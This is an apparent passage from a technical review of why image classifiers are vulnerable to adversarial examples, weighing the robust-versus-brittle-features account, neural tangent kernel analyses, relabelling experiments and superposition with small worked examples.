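The optimized data in adv-KIP can lower the error on attacked images either by making the kernel's predictions stable or by making PGD fail to find the perturbations that would change them, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. Adversarial training also relies on PGD, yet the networks it produces are much more robust to AutoAttack. One difference is that adversarial training attacks the network itself throughout training, whereas a network trained on optimized images is not attacked during training.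 Tsilivis and colleagues leave the reason for the gap in robustness as an open question.

Tsilivis and colleagues' results weaken the first of Ilyas and colleagues' two experiments, in which training on robustified images seemed to produce robustness. They made their own version of those images for the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but report similar findings for the published images under $\ell_2$ attacks. Singh and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet-18 trained on the published images had only 9.63% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD with a limit of 0.5, and 1.30% under $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a limit of $8/255$, even before any stronger attack.

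Tsilivis and colleagues say that these models fail once the perturbation is large enough, so some of the robustness to smaller perturbations may be real. Their result doesn't affect Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment, which measured only clean accuracy after training on mislabelled adversarial images.

### Robust data sets since 2022

Most later work on robust training data has been part of dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) still describes adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored in that field. It mentions GUARD, a method that penalizes curvature to make the distilled data more resistant to attack. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) adds adversarial training to distillation, and *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) examines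 whether distilled datasets are truly robust.

The survey also describes DD-RobustBench, a benchmark that compares distillation methods under attack on data sets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its results suggest that distilling more images per class does not always make the trained network more secure.

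## Does the decomposition explain adversarial examples?

According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial examples come from real but brittle patterns in the data. Kernel features would support this claim for ordinary networks if four premises held:

1. A trained network is similar enough to its tangent kernel for the kernel's features to describe it.
2. Those features belong to the data and do not merely reflect the choice of network or training sample.
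3. The brittle ones carry real information about the label.
4. Attacks succeed by changing these informative features and not by some other route.

### Networks that change their kernel

Ordinary networks train outside the lazy regime, so their tangent kernel changes during training. To measure how much this change matters, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, compared several networks, up to the size of a ResNet18, with their linearized versions. A linearized network is the first-order expansion of a network around its starting weights, so its tangent kernel stays fixed during training.

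One experiment kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced each image's label with the sign of its entry in an eigenvector of the kernel at initialization. This was repeated for eigenvectors with smaller and smaller eigenvalues. Both ordinary networks and their linearized versions became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell, and the ordinary networks also needed more training steps and moved their weights further. But the linearized models were much more accurate than the networks they approximated. The ranking reversed on other tasks. When the label was whether an image belonged to the first five CIFAR-10 classes or the last five, some ordinary networks did much better than their linearized versions, mostly with large training sets.

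So the kernel predicts which functions are hard for a network to learn, but not how accurate the network will be. That is enough for one part of the robustness argument, the claim that networks learn stable features first, because this claim depends only on the order of learning. The order seems to hold outside the lazy regime too.

The change in the kernel is more of a problem. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues track the alignment between a kernel and a target function $f$,

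$$\mathbb{E}_{x, x'}\left[f(x)\, \Theta_t(x, x')\, f(x')\right],$$

which is large when $f$ lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its own starting kernel. Its alignment with that function grew much more than its alignment with any of the other 999 functions they checked, whose relative alignments hardly changed. With the real labels, the share of the label pattern in the top 50 eigenvectors also rose considerably during training. In effect, training moves the function that the network is learning towards the top of the spectrum.

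This could break the link between large eigenvalues and robustness, as a constructed calculation with the four-point example shows. If training adds the term $100\, f_\infty(x) f_\infty(x')$ to the linear kernel, where $f_\infty$ is the full model, the largest eigenvalue rises from 16 to about 404 and its kernel feature becomes almost identical to $f_\infty$. This feature classifies all four clean inputs correctly but misclassifies all four under attack. The norm bound from the theory of stable features still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the feature is robust, because the added term makes the kernel distance between an input and its attacked version much larger.

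Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in a real trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe's finding about adversarial training depends on the answer. They measured how much of the empirical kernel's squared norm lies in its top 20 eigenvalues, $\sum_{i \le 20} \lambda_i^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, while training a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The share was considerably larger under adversarial than ordinary training. They conclude that the network learns to depend more on its most robust features.

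When Tsilivis and Kempe trained on MNIST against FGSM alone, the share fell below its level in ordinary training. They think this is probably related to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust to stronger ones. If so, the share tracks how robust a network is more closely than whether it was trained adversarially. They also froze the kernel partway through adversarial training and continued with the linearized network. Training stagnated but did not collapse, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was wider the earlier they froze the kernel. So changes in the kernel, which a fixed-kernel analysis leaves out, may be part of how networks become robust.

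### Features of the data or of the network

A kernel feature depends on the images, their labels and the architecture. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way tests how much the architecture matters. This preserves the images' lengths and inner products, so every feature of a fully connected kernel keeps its clean and robust accuracy. But it breaks up the patches that a convolutional kernel compares, so that kernel's features change.

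Cagnetta and colleagues describe a task on which this difference is extreme. Each input is a list of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first $d$ have a larger sum of squares than the rest. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not grow with $d$, while a fully connected one needs on the order of $d^2$.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found an architectural preference even where the data have no structure at all. They took Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction and the linear target $u^\top x$, with $u$ of length 1. The alignment of this target with the starting kernel is

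$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla^2_{x, w} f(x; w)\right] u \right\|^2,$$

where $\nabla^2_{x,w} f$ is the table of mixed derivatives with respect to the weights and the input. For convolutional networks this value varies a lot with $u$, and the networks learned the directions with high alignment better. The data treat all directions alike here, so the preference must come from the network.

The four-point example shows that the choice of kernel can reverse the order of the features without changing the fully trained model. Suppose the network multiplies coordinate 3 by 50 before anything else. Feature 3's eigenvalue rises from 0.04 to 100, which puts this brittle feature at the top of the spectrum. Only one linear function fits the four labels exactly, so the fully trained model and its adversarial examples stay the same. The two networks would differ early in training, because the rescaled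 one would learn feature 3 first.

A multiplier of 5 causes a different problem. The eigenvalues of features 2 and 3 are then both 1, so the split between them is no longer unique. One valid choice is the original pair, which gives one robust feature and one brittle feature, each right on three inputs out of four. Another is to take the sum and the difference of the two eigenvectors, scaled to length 1. The difference has a label weight of zero, so its kernel feature vanishes. The other kernel feature becomes

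$$f_2(x) + f_3(x) = x^{(2)} + 5\,x^{(3)}.$$

It classifies two inputs correctly and outputs zero on the other two, and an attack with a limit of 0.2 defeats it on every input. The robust feature has disappeared, although the model has not changed. When eigenvalues are close but not equal, a slightly different training sample could have the same effect.

Tsilivis and Kempe score features one at a time, but scoring those with similar eigenvalues as a group would avoid the ambiguity. Their plots look much the same for fully connected and convolutional kernels on cars and aeroplanes, so the data probably shape the leading features. But this similarity doesn't strongly support the claim that each individual brittle feature, far down the spectrum where the eigenvalues are close together, is a property of the photographs.

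### The relabelling experiment with four points

The best evidence that brittle features carry real information comes from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network only on mislabelled adversarial examples, and it classified clean images well above chance. We can work through each step exactly in the four-point example. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

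The full model has positive weights on all four coordinates, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ pushes an input towards a target label $t$ by adding $t\epsilon$ to each coordinate. Suppose each of the four inputs appears once with target $+1$ and once with target $-1$, as would happen on average with random targets. This gives eight altered inputs, $\tilde{x} = x + t\epsilon \mathbf{1}$, each with label $t$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the original model assigns all eight to their targets.

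Now fit a new linear model $w$ to the altered inputs by least squares. The targets are unrelated to the original inputs, so the averages that determine the fit are simple:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x} \tilde{x}^\top] = \mathrm{diag}(s_1^2, \dots, s_4^2) + \epsilon^2\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t\, \tilde{x}] = \epsilon \mathbf{1}.$$

Solving $\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[t\,\tilde{x}]$ gives

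$$w_i = \frac{\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon^2 \sum_k 1/s_k^2} \cdot \frac{1}{s_i^2}.$$

The fraction in front is the same for every coordinate, so the weights are proportional to $1/s_i^2$, or 0.25, 4, 100 and 400. On a clean input, coordinate $i$ has size $s_i$, so its contribution is proportional to $1/s_i$. The four contributions have relative sizes 0.5, 2, 10 and 20, and each is positive if its coordinate has the same sign as the true label and negative otherwise.

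| Clean input | Contributions, relative to the true label | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 + 2 + 10 − 20 | −7.5 | Wrong |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 + 2 − 10 + 20 | 12.5 | Right |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 − 2 + 10 + 20 | 28.5 | Right |
| $x_4$ | −0.5 + 2 + 10 + 20 | 31.5 | Right |

The new model is right on three of the four clean inputs, although half of its training labels were wrong. It relies on brittle features much more than the original did. In the original model, all four features contribute equally on clean inputs, but in the new one feature 4 outweighs the other three combined on every input. This is because a shift of 0.2 is four times the 0.05 by which coordinate 4 normally varies. The target is easiest to infer from the coordinates that vary least in the data.

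But the attack also shifts coordinates 1 and 2 by 0.2 towards the target. A model that could use only these two robust coordinates would give them weights in the same proportion, 0.25 to 4, and would also be right on three of the four clean inputs. Goh raised this objection to the original experiment in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) and calculated that robust features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that the new model reached with random targets.

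Fixed targets remove the ambiguity. With two classes, a fixed target means always pushing an input towards the opposite label, so that the robust coordinates now point to the wrong answer. Repeating the least-squares fit on this data, with different features available to the new model, gives:

| Features available to the new model | Clean accuracy, random targets | Clean accuracy, fixed targets |
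| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 (robust) | 75% | 25% |
| 3 and 4 (brittle) | 75% | 75% |
| All four | 75% | 100% |

The score of 100% has a simple explanation. On every altered input, the original model outputs exactly 2.25 in the direction of the target. Dividing its weights by 2.25 therefore fits the new training set perfectly, and no other weights do. The new model is a scaled copy of the old one. (If the limit is below about 0.06, the attack fails to fool the original model, and the new model is wrong on all four clean inputs.)

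Unlike the example, the real experiment gave a lower score with fixed targets than with random ones. But in both cases the new model scores far above chance with fixed targets. Robust features alone could not achieve this, so some brittle patterns in the photographs must predict the label. The experiment does not show whether these patterns correspond to the brittle kernel features, and no one appears to have run it feature by feature on a kernel model of real images.

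### Signal that only some learners use

A pattern can predict the label and still be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should help under different ways of learning, not only when a network trains on labels. They tested three kinds of self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels:

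- Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to images.

Li and colleagues made one set of images from the features of an adversarially trained network and another from those of an ordinary network, using the image-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues used for their robustified images and for the control. They trained models on each set in four ways, including training on labels, and fitted a linear classifier to each model's outputs. They then divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same way of learning reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. They conclude that non-robust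 features are shortcuts, specific to one way of learning.

The measurement is useful, but the conclusion depends on what "real" means. A learner that fills in missing patches gains very little from a pattern that changes each pixel by a few steps of brightness, however well the pattern predicts the label. Suppose a linear model must compress each input in the four-point example to two numbers and reconstruct it with the smallest squared error. It keeps coordinates 1 and 2, which vary most, and discards coordinates 3 and 4, though all four predict the label equally well. A self-supervised learner can therefore ignore a feature that contains real information about the label.

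Another difficulty is that the non-robust set comes from the outputs of an ordinary network, which, according to Tsilivis and Kempe, uses robust features as well as brittle ones. This set differs from the relabelled adversarial examples, in which fixed targets make the robust features point away from the assigned label. Still, the result limits what Ilyas and colleagues' evidence can establish. The brittle patterns are real in the sense that they predict labels on new images, which is a weaker sense of "real" than most people would expect.

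### Attacks without a useful feature

In the kernel setting, the prediction is a sum of kernel features, so every attack changes the prediction by changing those features. The same would be true of any other way to split the prediction into parts. The split explains adversarial examples only if attacks work mainly through features that are useful on clean inputs, and Tsilivis and Kempe do not measure how much of an attack's effect comes from these features.

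A feature can be both useful and brittle without containing a useful brittle pattern. Goh gave two ways to build such a feature in a linear model. One combines many weak brittle features into an accurate one, like the average of faint coordinates in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The other mixes a robust feature with a brittle one that has no predictive value.

For a small example of contamination, let $x_r$ equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $x_n$ be $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random. The feature

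$$f(x) = x_r + 50\, x_n$$

is always right on clean inputs, because the second term is never larger than 0.5. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.05 shifts the output by 2.55 and makes it always wrong. Under both definitions in use, $f$ is a useful non-robust feature. But all of its usefulness comes from $x_r$ and nearly all of its brittleness from $x_n$, and dropping $x_n$ would make it robust at no cost in accuracy. A plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy can't distinguish this case from a faint but informative pattern. Some of the useful non-robust features that Tsilivis and Kempe found could be of this kind.

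The relabelling experiment distinguishes them. If one attacks $f$ with random targets and fits a new linear model to the results, its weight on $x_n$ is 10,000 times its weight on $x_r$. The new model relies on $x_n$ and is right half the time on clean inputs, which is no better than guessing. With fixed targets, it learns $x_r$ with the wrong sign and is always wrong. Contamination alone therefore cannot explain the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues' network reached with fixed targets.

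Some adversarial examples contain no useful feature, however. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a comment in *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'*. His result is compatible with the relabelling experiment because the two concern different adversarial examples. An attacker looks for any change that raises the loss, whether it imitates another class or exploits a flaw in one particular network. Useful features can therefore explain many adversarial examples, but not all.

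If brittle features in the data were the only weakness, a network trained on images without them should be robust. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network in the ordinary way on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacking it with perturbations of up to $4/255$. Its accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. The images may still contain some brittle features, but Li and colleagues reasonably infer that part of the weakness comes from the model and its training.

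The other test is whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Those made against one label-trained network misled others with different architectures, such as a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3. They transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. If adversarial examples depended only on patterns in the images, the training method should matter less. Kernel features are partly compatible with this result because their label weights depend on what the network learns to predict. But this form of the kernel theory covers training on labels with the squared loss, so it does not predict how well attacks transfer to a network trained without labels.

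### Interference between features in superposition

A newer account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, features are directions in a network's activations, not functions built from a kernel's eigenvectors. With more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. This is called interference.

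Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a task in which the input lists the evidence for each of $k$ classes and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ numbers with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores class $c$ with a weight vector $w_c$. The most effective change of a given Euclidean length for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

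$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

In a constructed example, a network has four classes but only two dimensions. The directions of classes 1 and 2 are at right angles, and those of classes 3 and 4 are opposite them, respectively. The network scores class 1 as $x^{(1)} - x^{(3)}$ and class 2 as $x^{(2)} - x^{(4)}$, and the scores of classes 3 and 4 are the negatives of these. For the input $(1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$, class 1 scores 0.9 and class 2 scores 0.8. The attack given by the formula lowers coordinates 1 and 4 and raises coordinates 2 and 3. Changing each by 0.03 gives $(0.97, 0.93, 0.13, 0.07)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but it now scores 0.84 and class 2 scores 0.86. Half of the effect comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not matter. With four dimensions, the network could score each class by its own evidence, and this attack would fail.

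In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, PGD found perturbations close to those given by the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks more often when the networks arranged the classes similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred. A shared arrangement of classes is a more specific explanation of transfer than the idea that networks learn similar features.

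They also trained vision transformers, which classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. They used only the output weights to predict how far each attack would move the score of every class other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between these predictions and the attacks' estimated effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

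The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack has few ways to move the scores in only two dimensions, so the design itself produces part of the correlation. The narrow layer also cut clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The low correlation suggests that interference between classes explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions. But stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the representation of a network without a narrow layer from 29 effective dimensions to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

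Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and seriously consider that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and, with one exception, made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

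Their evidence from real networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on several ResNet18s to describe each network's activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but robust networks might instead compute fewer things, which would also make their activations easier to describe. No one can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing anything else, so the evidence for the causal claim comes from the small models.

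The four-point example is vulnerable without superposition. Its four features are perpendicular to one another in four dimensions, but an attacker can still defeat it on every input. Brittle features and interference can each produce adversarial examples without the other, and an ordinary network may well have both.

The relabelling experiment does not separate them either. In the network with four classes and two dimensions, an attack towards class 2 raises coordinate 2 and lowers coordinate 4 whatever the input's class, while its effect on coordinates 1 and 3 varies. A second network trained on such attacks could therefore correctly learn that coordinate 2 indicates class 2. Gorton and Lewis interpret Ilyas and colleagues' result in much the same way. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of parts of the network that are useful on clean images.
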